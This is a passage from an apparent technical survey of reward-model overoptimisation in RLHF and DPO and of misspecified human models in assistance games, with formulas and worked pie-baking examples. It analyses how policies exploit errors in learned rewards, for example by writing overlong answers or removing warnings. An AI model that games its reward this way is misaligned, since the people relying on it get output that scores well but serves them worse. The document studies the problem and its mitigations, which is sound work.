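Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound that separates the two ingredients of this failure. Write $D$ for the distribution of the reward model's training data and $r^*$ for the true reward. For a fixed prompt,

$$\Big|\mathbb E_{\pi}[\hat r]-\mathbb E_{\pi}[r^*]\Big|\;\le\;\mathcal C(\pi)\,\sqrt{\mathbb E_{D}\big[(\hat r-r^*)^2\big]},\qquad \mathcal C(\pi)=\sqrt{\mathbb E_{D}\big[(\pi/D)^2\big]}$$

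The square root on the left is the reward model's typical error on its own data. The *coverage coefficient* $\mathcal C$ measures how far the policy has moved from that data, and equals 1 when the two distributions agree. The bound requires that the policy produce only outputs that the data could have contained. The proof rewrites the policy's average error as an average over the data, with each error weighted by $\pi/D$, and applies the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.

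In the example, the typical error is 0.25. The coverage coefficient is 1.2 at λ = 1, 3.4 at λ = 0.5 and 27.8 at λ = 0.25. At λ = 0.25, the bound on the gap between learned and true reward is 7.03. The actual gap is also 7.03, so the bound is almost exact here.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses a similar pair of quantities to bound the policy's regret, which is how much worse the policy does than the best policy for the true reward. Collecting more labels shrinks the error, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large. The method therefore chooses which responses to label so that this factor stays small.

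*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) examines how a reward model's error affects regret when there are finitely many states and actions. It measures error as the expected absolute difference between the learned and true rewards on the data, divided by the range of the true reward. If the data gives every state-action pair positive probability, a sufficiently small error guarantees regret as small as desired. But for any fixed error ε, if a bad policy uses only state-action pairs whose total probability in the data is below ε, some reward model with error at most ε makes that policy optimal. One such model matches the true reward except on the pairs the bad policy uses, where it assigns the true reward's maximum value. The paper also shows that similar failures remain possible when training penalises distance from a reference policy.

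The first result is less reassuring than it seems, because the error it requires shrinks with the dangerous response's reference probability. In the three-response example, an expected error below 0.006 (in the table's units) would guarantee that the dangerous response scores lower than the good one. The reward model's error is 0.008, which is slightly too high. If the dangerous response had a reference probability of one in a billion, the guarantee would require an error below six in a billion. A language model can produce enormously many responses that are at least that rare.

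These are worst cases, and they don't show how well test accuracy predicts the final policy's performance in practice. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as learned rewards, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the learned model's accuracy with the share of the possible improvement in true reward that a policy trained on the learned model achieved.

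A reward model's accuracy was a useful but rough guide to the policy's result. The rank correlation between the two was 0.75 under *best-of-n* sampling, where the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, and 0.61 under reinforcement learning with PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different policies. Under PPO, accuracy was most informative when the test compared very good responses with middling ones, probably because PPO pushes the policy further towards the top of the range. Testing on more responses per prompt also improved the prediction, even with the same annotation budget.

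### The curves of 2022

Most measurements of overoptimisation follow a design by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Buying enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a *gold* reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy and scored its responses with the gold model.

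They measured the amount of optimisation by $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. For best-of-n the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so 1,000 samples correspond to 5.9 and 60,000 to 10. Two simple formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficient α describes the early gains, and β how quickly errors reduce them. Each method has its own α and β. Setting the derivative to zero puts the best-of-n peak at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and the curve returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing runs with up to 1,000 samples, and it also held in a later run with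 up to 60,000.

Larger proxies were more robust. For reinforcement learning, the same α fit every reward model size, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. If α/β were 3, to use an invented figure, reducing β by a quarter would move the peak to 2.7 times the distance and make it twice as high. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

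Why does the gold score fall at all, when it could simply level off? Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, and both have mean zero. Then responses with learned score $\hat x$ have an average true reward of

$$\mathbb E[X\mid \hat X=\hat x]=\hat x\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

where $X$ is the true reward and $Z$ the noise. If the two variances are equal, the policy gets half of the improvement that the reward model reports, but it never gets worse. Gao and colleagues conclude that something else must explain the decline, and they mostly blame responses unlike the training data. For example, longer answers may always be better in the data, so the reward model learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than anyone wants.

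Because the gold model is also a program, the experiment measures errors in copying the labels but not errors in the labels themselves, such as those made when raters misjudge what they see.

### The same pattern without a reward model, and with more data

DPO skips the separate reward model but can still overoptimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two relatives with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven strengths of the KL constraint, and GPT-4 judged the summaries against ones written by people.

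All three methods showed the familiar pattern of quality rising and then falling as the policy moved away from the reference. Under loose constraints, the best model often appeared after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the two responses, deteriorated less, and at the largest size it showed little or no decline. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, although a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well.

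This happens partly because comparisons constrain DPO only through the responses people compared. Many policies fit those comparisons equally well but differ in how much probability they give to everything else. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little to no relation between the accuracy of the implied reward and the quality of the summaries, so that accuracy did not help in choosing among the policies. Correcting for length changed the trade-off but did not remove the hump.

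The 2022 experiments left open how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for a simplified model in which the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no method can improve the expected true reward by more than

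$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to the prompt at hand. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $N$ normal draws lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. Beyond those responses the policy has nothing to go on. The bound implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A larger budget brings no further guaranteed gain and risks overoptimisation.

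The experiments on how gains depend on data used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, with an $R^2$ between 0.97 and 0.99 for noiseless labels and about 0.95 for noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its slow growth. Under the $\sqrt{\log M}$ rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million multiplies the data-dependent part of the gain by only 1.4. The experiments selected and reweighted responses from a fixed policy, leaving full policy training and human labels for future work.

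### How much the KL penalty can do

In the three-response example, a KL penalty with λ near 0.9 prevents the damage, but finding that value requires knowing the true reward. Gao and colleagues also found that in their reinforcement learning runs the penalty worked like early stopping. It kept the policy from moving as far from its starting point but didn't change the gold score at any given KL divergence. They warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

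Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that under some conditions no limit on KL divergence from the reference policy is safe. They write the learned reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $x$ eventually becomes larger than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$. Such distributions tend to produce very large outliers, like those seen in incomes and stock returns. If the learned reward of the reference policy's responses is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target and any KL limit above zero, some policy within the limit has an average learned reward above the target. If $V$ is light-tailed, the average true reward of these policies approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's as the limit shrinks.

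The construction raises the total probability of responses scoring above a high threshold $t$ to $c/t$. Those responses then add at least about $c$ to the average score. The KL divergence is roughly $c/t$ times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability increased.

Suppose scores above $x$ have probability $x^{-3}$, and take $c=10$. With a threshold of 1,000, the policy produces a response scoring above the threshold 1% of the time, and the KL divergence is 0.15. With a threshold of a million, the divergence is 0.0003, and the gain in average score is still at least 10. If the scores followed a standard normal distribution instead, giving a 1% probability to scores above 1,000 would require a divergence of about 5,000.

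If $V$ and $X$ are independent and both light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without bound. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found mostly light tails, with one ambiguous case on random text. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Producing the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

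So heavy tails probably don't explain the declines others measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true reward depend on each other, as they do in the three-response example, where the most overrated response is also the worst. Even errors that average zero at every level of quality can make selecting by score useless. In one of their examples, $V$ is a standard normal variable, and the reward model is exact except on responses with $V$ between −1 and 1, where it adds normal noise with variance 4. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors. As selection favours higher scores, the average true reward of the selected responses goes to zero, the same as picking at random.

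A bounded reward, such as a rubric score capped at 1, can't have heavy tails. But capping the reward changes the objective when true rewards vary enormously, as they do for an agent that trades stocks.

### Mistakes among the best responses

With a bounded reward, what matters is whether the top of the scale is accurate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, work this out for a case where the reference policy's true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that a response's reward is also its percentile. They assume that the reward model shuffles these percentiles by some function $f$ without changing their distribution. The trained policy's expected true reward, which is also its win rate against the reference, is then

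$$\frac{\int_0^1 f^{-1}(u)\,e^{u/\lambda}\,du}{\lambda\,(e^{1/\lambda}-1)}$$

Here $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true percentile of a response with learned percentile $u$. The factor $e^{u/\lambda}$ gives most of the weight to the highest scores. At λ = 0.1, the top tenth of the scale gets 63% of the weight.

Suppose the reward model ranks the best half of the responses in reverse order. As λ falls, the win rate rises from 50% to about 63% and then returns to 50%, because the model gives the top score to a response of median quality. If the model reverses the worst half instead, strong optimisation still finds the best response and the win rate approaches 100%. The two reward models make the same number of mistakes, so measuring overall accuracy would not distinguish them.

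Good training data for the top of the reward scale is scarce because the reference policy rarely writes excellent answers. Developers can take them from a stronger model, but the reward model may then learn to reward that model's style. Zhang and colleagues use rubrics to limit the influence of style. They show GPT-4.1 two strong answers to the same prompt and ask it to add criteria that tell them apart. Then they rescore the candidates, take the new top two and repeat.

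An 8-billion-parameter base model was trained with these rubrics and compared with a stronger version of the same model. On medical questions, its win rate was 21.7% with rubrics written from the prompt alone, 22.4% with rubrics refined using one pair of merely good answers, and 34.4% with rubrics refined using four diverse pairs of excellent answers. The score on HealthBench, a separate test with criteria from experts, rose from 0.30 to 0.35. Since GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the contests, anything it consistently overlooks would not show up in the win rates. Rubrics are also weak at comparing the best answers, where accurate scoring matters most, because two answers that meet every criterion get the same score even if one is excellent and the other merely very good.

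### Ensembles and robust objectives

Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree, using either the lowest of their scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose five models each have a 50% chance of overrating the dangerous response. The lowest score is too high only if all five overrate it, which has a probability of about 3% if their errors are independent.

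Coste and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024), tried this in a version of Gao's setup. It practically eliminated overoptimisation for best-of-n sampling and reduced it for PPO, where adding a small KL penalty prevented it. However, models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues, in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), found that ensembles did better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when only the fine-tuning differed. Even the better ensembles did not stop every exploit, because sometimes all the members made the same error.

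Robust optimisation needs only one reward model. The standard version considers every reward function within some distance δ of the learned one and maximises the policy's reward under the worst of them. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this is too pessimistic and minimise the worst-case regret instead. A policy then loses points only for doing worse than another policy would have done under the same reward function. If the errors on all responses to a prompt can add up to at most δ, the worst-case regret is

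$$\delta+\max_i\big(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i\big)-\sum_i \pi_i\hat r_i$$

In the worst case, the whole error falls on one high-scoring response that the policy seldom produces. The best policy therefore spreads its probability over several responses, giving more to those with higher scores. In practice, the method adds a small bonus to the reward in GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt.

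In a test with a gold model, this approach reached a peak gold score of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for plain GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. The standard robust method reached only 0.79, so it did worse than the two methods that don't hedge against errors in the reward.

In the three-response example, both versions get a lower expected true reward than the untrained reference policy, which gets 0.39. With δ set to 8, the total error in the learned scores, the standard method gives each response a probability of one third and has an expected true reward of −1.3. The regret method gives the useless, good and dangerous responses probabilities of 0.17, 0.29 and 0.54, and has an expected true reward of −2.4. Both methods allow for the same size of error on every response, regardless of how many comparisons covered it, and neither formula includes the reference probabilities. The practical algorithm is better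 protected than this exact solution because it starts from a trained model and seldom samples the rare dangerous response.

### Choices that do not fit the Bradley-Terry model

The errors so far have come from too little data. A reward model can also be wrong because people don't choose in the way the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, and more comparisons of the same kind don't correct this *misspecification*.

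When people compare short clips of behaviour, the usual assumption is that they prefer the clip with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that they prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one closer to the best possible behaviour. Suppose that in one clip the robot rolls out dough for Alice's pie and in the other it wanders around the kitchen. Neither clip contains a finished pie, so both have a total reward of zero, but people would prefer the first. A reward model built on totals can fit this preference only by assigning reward to rolling dough, and a robot trained on that model might keep rolling dough.

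The regret model described people's actual choices better than the usual model, and policies trained with it tended to perform better. Even when each model has unlimited data generated by its own assumption, only the regret model is guaranteed to identify the best policies. But computing regret is difficult because it requires an estimate of how well the best policy would do.

Comparing answers to the same prompt protects against one kind of misspecification, a disturbance that shifts the ratings of all those answers equally. For example, annotators may give low marks to every answer to an upsetting question. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that fits differences between numerical ratings of answers to the same prompt, which cancels out such disturbances. For a finite set of candidate reward functions, this removes the corresponding error from the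 paper's guarantee. For linear reward functions, it can also make the estimates noisier, so neither fitting differences nor fitting the ratings directly is always better.

### Annotators who want different things

Differences between annotators do not cancel out. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The second group might judge by a criterion the data doesn't record, such as whether a child could follow the answer. A beats B in 60% of comparisons, and B beats C every time. If a single hidden score produced these choices, A would also beat C almost every time, but it does so in only 60% of comparisons.

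Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to such data still produces scores. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores satisfy, for each response $a$,

$$\sum_{b\ne a}\sigma\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)\big)=\sum_{b\ne a}P(a\succ b)$$

The left side is larger for responses with higher scores, so the scores rank the responses by the sum of their win rates. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) and pointed out that it is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. In the example, the sums are 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C, so B gets the highest score although 60% of annotators prefer A to B. A would have scored highest if the data had not included C, which every annotator ranks below B.

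Fitting a reward to comparisons also loses how much each choice matters to people. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer a short answer about a medicine by 1 point, and 30% need a version with a warning, which they value 10 points more. Averaged over all annotators, the version with the warning is worth 2.3 points more. But if annotators always choose the answer they prefer, the short answer wins 70% of comparisons and gets the higher score, so strong optimisation removes the warning for everyone.

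Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that the reward model should predict a distribution of scores for each response. A wide distribution is a sign that hidden differences affect people's choices. Developers can optimise a low percentile of the scores so that the policy avoids responses that some people would strongly dislike. In tests on data that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, this made a language model less vulnerable to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around its safety training. Although the distribution shows that people disagree, the policy can't learn from it what a particular user wants.

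## Errors in the assistant's model of the person

An assistant in an assistance game doesn't train against a fitted reward model, but it still has to get from what a person does to what the person wants. Developers make two assumptions for it. They choose which goals are possible and how likely each one is at the start, and they choose the human model that turns actions into evidence. When the person takes action $a$ in state $s$, the assistant applies Bayes' rule:

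$$b'(\theta)=\frac{b(\theta)\,\pi^H(a\mid s;\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}b(\theta')\,\pi^H(a\mid s;\theta')}$$

Here $b$ is the belief before the action and $b'$ the belief after it. The odds between two goals are easier to follow, because the denominator cancels:

$$\frac{b'(\theta_1)}{b'(\theta_2)}=\frac{b(\theta_1)}{b(\theta_2)}\times\frac{\pi^H(a\mid s;\theta_1)}{\pi^H(a\mid s;\theta_2)}$$

Each action multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which comes entirely from the human model.

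### A goal that is not on the list

A goal that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the person does, because its numerator in Bayes' rule is zero after every action. A very small prior is much less harmful. Suppose the robot in Alice's kitchen gives cherry a prior of one in a million and uses the human model from before, with β = 2. Each trip she makes for cherries multiplies the odds of cherry against any other filling by $e^2$, about 7.4. After seven trips, cherry is more likely than not.

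If an assistant's set of possible goals omits the person's true goal, it can become nearly certain of a wrong one. Suppose Alice wants a pie that is two-thirds cherry and one-third apple, but the robot considers only plain apple, blueberry and cherry pies. In nine trips, she fetches cherries six times and apples three times. The odds of cherry over apple rise to $e^{2(6-3)}$, about 400 to 1, and the robot becomes 99.8% sure that she wants plain cherry. It will not ask her, because at that confidence the expected benefit of a question is too small to justify asking.

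The general rule is that, over many independent actions, the belief moves towards the listed goal whose predicted behaviour is closest to the person's real behaviour $q$. On average, each action changes the log-odds by

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim q}\left[\log\frac{\pi^H(a;\theta_1)}{\pi^H(a;\theta_2)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi^H_{\theta_2}\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi^H_{\theta_1}\big)$$

Only the difference between the two divergences matters. Both can be large, and the belief will still become certain.

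In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2023) simulated an assistant that helps someone plan a day trip. The assistant represented its belief with a finite sample of candidate reward functions, which could not cover every possible one. Late in the episodes, every method they tested had low uncertainty but a high error in the inferred reward.

An assistant can watch for actions that are improbable under every goal on its list. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that a robot that sees such actions would typically lose confidence and choose not to act. But this warning can come after the robot has become confident in a wrong goal. If Alice wanted plain cherry, she would still fetch apples on three or more of nine trips about 6% of the time. That is not improbable enough to be a clear warning, yet the robot is already 99.8% sure that she wants plain cherry.

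### A wrong account of how people act

Inference can fail even when the list of goals is complete. Suppose Alice wants cherries, but they are behind the milk, so she takes them on only 40% of her trips and takes the apples in front on the other 60%. The robot's human model leaves out the effort of moving the milk. After 15 trips for apples and 10 for cherries, the robot's odds are $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1, that Alice wants apples. More observation makes the robot more confident in the wrong goal. If its model included the effort, the ten trips for cherries would far outweigh the fifteen for apples.

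*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared a robot that knew what kind of irrationality a simulated person had with one that always assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10. In random decision problems and in a driving task, the wrong model hurt inference far more than the irrationality did. In one example, a person in a grid sees no more than four steps ahead and walks to the only reward in view, without considering another that is out of view. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the chosen reward can't be much smaller than the other one.

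### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from biases

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a robot can't learn both the human model and the reward function from observed behaviour alone. In the paper, a *planner* is whatever turns a person's reward function into a policy, including all the person's biases. Suppose the robot already knows what Alice would do in every situation. It still has to find a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ such that $p(R)$ is her policy. Some planner fits any given reward function, because a planner could produce her policy whatever reward function it received.

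Some of these fits are absurd. Alice might want nothing and still act as she does. She might be perfectly rational and get a reward of 1 for exactly the actions she takes. Or she might hate those actions and always choose the option she likes least. Reversing both signs in any sensible pair $(p,R)$ also gives another fit, in which she wants the opposite of what we think and is bad at getting it.

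Choosing the simplest explanation that fits does not identify the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. In any reasonable programming language, the absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits can be, and the reversed twin is about as simple as the original. They also argue, without a proof, that the sensible pair is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify, for instance, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Watching Alice in more environments may not help, because each pair can already account for everything she would do.

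In their own example, a poker player, also called Alice, holds a very strong hand against Bob, who bets as though his were stronger. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that he will win. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. We could tell them apart by learning how she reached her decision, or by watching her when she already knows Bob's hand, but both methods rely on assumptions about how people think.

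Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. People must share some of them to agree about what someone else wants. Boltzmann rationality is a strong one, since it fixes the planner and leaves only the reward to infer. A weaker one is that the person has some biases from a short list, and the assistant has to infer which.

De Peuter and Kaski simulated tourists choosing from 100 attractions. About half the tourists refused to consider adding anything more than 500 metres from their current route. If a tourist turns down a distant museum, the reason could be the museum or the distance. If the tourist then accepts a nearby museum, distance is the more likely reason. After 11 interactions, an assistant that inferred both a tourist's interests and whether they had this bias did significantly better than versions that assumed everyone had the bias or nobody did.

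In a second task, simulated managers who over- or underestimated demand ran an inventory. They earned an average of 124 alone and 186 with the assistant's advice. A program that knew the true reward and made every decision itself earned 188. These results show how much the advice helped when the assistant had a correct list of biases. Apart from the unknown parameters, the assistant's human model matched the simulated people's behaviour, so the experiments did not test errors in the model itself.

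### How much a small error costs

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred goals. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one for a learner that picks the reward parameters under which the observed actions are most probable.

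The discouraging theorem covers problems with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any dataset and any assumed human model, there is a true human policy that is as close to the model as you like, yet makes the squared error in the inferred parameters more than half the largest possible squared distance between two sets of parameters. This policy differs from the model only at the exact actions in the dataset, and real people are unlikely to differ from the model in that way.

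The encouraging theorem adds two conditions. The data must single out one best θ under the true human policy, and both the true policy $\pi^*$ and the assumed one $\tilde\pi$ must be *strongly log-concave* in θ, with a constant $c$ that measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves. Roughly, once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Then

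$$\mathbb E\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac2c\;\mathbb E_s\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

so a better human model guarantees a smaller bound on the error. The condition sounds mild, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it.

Hong and colleagues' experiments agreed with the bound. They used three small grid worlds and a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. Ten people played the landing game, and many crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these people. As they moved the learner's human model step by step from near-optimal play towards this policy, the error in the inferred reward fell. In each experiment, though, the unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of the pad, so there were few ways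 for the inferred reward to be wrong.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic. They object that the distance between parameters is a poor measure of error, because a tiny reward function and its negative are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders. Their own measure runs from 0 to 1 and is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. They prove that if the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or how actions change the world, the error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, the level at which two reward functions are nearly unrelated.

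Some rewards cancel out at one discount factor but not at another. Suppose Alice receives a reward of $\gamma\Phi$ when she enters a room and a penalty of Φ one step later, when she leaves. If her discount factor is γ, the discounted penalty exactly cancels the reward, so the room makes no difference to her. If her discount factor is 0.01 lower, each visit is worth 0.01Φ, which is 10 when Φ is 1,000. A learner that confuses the two discount factors can therefore infer a large incentive that doesn't exist or miss one that does.

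Both papers consider errors in the discount factor, and their different assumptions explain most of the disagreement. Hong and colleagues limit the size of the rewards and assume that the data identify them, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real cases. Even under these assumptions, the guarantee can be weak. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, Hong's formula guarantees only that the divergence between the two policies is at most about 9. Skalse and Abate's theorems allow any reward function, and they acknowledge that a restricted set might avoid the problem. For example, a robot that knows Alice cares only about the finished pie has no reason to consider strange rewards for entering rooms. But restricting the set again risks leaving out the true goal.

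Some errors are harmless in this theory. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner with the wrong β still ranks all policies correctly, because it gets only the scale of the reward wrong. But that result assumes unlimited data, and β matters a good deal when a robot has seen one trip to the fridge and has to decide whether to ask. If Alice's true β is 0.5 and the robot assumes 2, the probability it gives to the filling she fetched rises from a third to 0.79, when it should rise only to 0.45.

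### People who are still finding out what they like

The standard assistance game assumes the person knows θ. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) drops this assumption. A *bandit* is a problem of choosing repeatedly among options, or arms, whose average rewards are unknown. In each round of the paper's game, the person suggests an arm, the robot pulls that arm or a different one, and the person experiences the reward. The robot sees only the suggestions.

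If the person already knows the best arm and suggests it more often than any other, the robot can pull the arm suggested most often and make only a limited number of mistakes, however long the game lasts. But if the person is still learning which arm is best, the same robot can keep making mistakes forever.

Suppose Alice knows that she enjoys 60% of apple pies. She would enjoy 80% of rhubarb pies but has never had one. Her first rhubarb pie happens to be bad, so she asks for apple from then on. The robot assumes she knows her own tastes, so each request makes it more certain that she prefers apple, and it never bakes rhubarb again. Alice would have made the same mistake alone, but the robot could have corrected it by baking more rhubarb pies. Chan and colleagues prove that if the person most often suggests whatever has been best so far, a robot can lead the pair to the best option in the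 long run by trying each option from time to time, less and less often, and otherwise following the most common suggestion. When they computed good policies for a robot that models the person's learning, the robot explored on the person's behalf, then watched what the person chose, then settled on an option. The robot skipped the exploring stage when it assumed that the person already knew their own preferences.

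A person who decides well alone isn't always the easiest to help. In a multi-armed bandit problem, one simple strategy is to repeat an arm after a success and switch after a failure. Someone who follows it alone never stops returning to bad arms. But a robot that knows the person's strategy can infer from each suggestion whether the last pull succeeded, so it can do as well as if it saw the rewards itself. This advantage depends on the robot having the right model of the person. If it took each switch as a change of taste, it would learn the wrong thing.

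### Literal and pragmatic readings

People who know that a robot is watching may act differently to make their goals clear. A *literal* robot assumes that the person pursues the goal as if alone. A *pragmatic* robot assumes that the person chooses actions partly to inform a literal robot, so it infers more from each action.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. The pavement is always allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a person who isn't thinking about the robot is equally likely to use either, while a person who wants to teach it always walks on the grass. The robot starts at even odds and sees a person take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person isn't teaching, lowers its belief that grass is allowed to a third. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, lowers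 it to zero, which is far too low if the person wasn't.

Milli and Dragan proved that, in any game with a shared reward, a robot that wrongly assumes the person is teaching it never does better than a robot that wrongly assumes the person is ignoring it. A literal robot assumes a literal person, who ignores the robot, while a pragmatic robot assumes a teaching person. Each robot is a best response to the person it assumes, so a literal person does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pragmatic one, and a teaching person does at least as well with a pragmatic robot as with a literal one. The proof also assumes that teaching a literal robot does not make things worse, so a teaching person does at least as well with that robot as a literal person does. The result follows from combining this with the comparison for the literal person.

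They then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 online participants walked through grids with safe and dangerous tiles. Some earned points only for their own walk. Others knew that a learner would see their walk and that the learner's points would be added to their bonus. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did badly with people who weren't teaching. More surprisingly, it did slightly worse than the literal robot even with people who were teaching, though the difference wasn't significant.

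Part of the explanation is that the teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the people asked to teach. In simulations, this mix of people cut the pragmatic robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot. That drop is too small to explain the result, so people must also have departed from the model in ways nobody has identified.

The pragmatic robot did no better with a human model that predicted people more accurately. Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen using an example with two goals and three actions. One action occurs only under the first goal, another only under the second, and the third under both. They compare two human models. The first makes the observed actions four times as probable as the second does, mostly because it correctly predicts how often people take the action that occurs only under the second goal. That action reveals the goal under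 either model, so the extra accuracy doesn't help the robot infer the goal. The second model better predicts the action that occurs under both goals, and it gives the true goals a higher probability, 0.148 against 0.125. Laidlaw and colleagues later compared several human models in Minecraft.

### The ceiling on a literal robot's belief

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend the pragmatic reading. In their example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places a block, then the robot places the last one. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong block scores −1.

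Let $b$ be the robot's prior for the wide shape, and suppose the person puts a block at the side. A perfectly rational person who wants the wide shape always does this. One who wants the tall shape and ignores the robot does it half the time. A literal robot's belief in the wide shape becomes

$$b'=\frac{b\cdot 1}{b\cdot 1+(1-b)\cdot\frac12}=\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

This is the highest the belief can rise in one move. Assuming the person is more rational doesn't help, since the formula already assumes perfect rationality. With $b=0.25$, the belief rises to only 0.4, so the robot puts its block on top and finishes the tall shape. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot becomes certain of the tall shape and finishes it with a block at the side. Someone who wants the wide shape therefore has no move that gets it, and the same is true for any prior below one third. More generally, if the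 action is one of $k$ best actions for the true goal and one of $m$ for the other goal, the belief can rise to at most $mb/(mb+k(1-b))$.

A pragmatic robot escapes the ceiling by considering how the person's move would affect a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes. Take $b=0.25$ and a rationality parameter of 1 for the literal robot. After a block at the side, that robot adds another at the side with probability 0.40. After a block on top, it adds another on top with probability 0.12. The person can then compare the expected rewards:

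| The person wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

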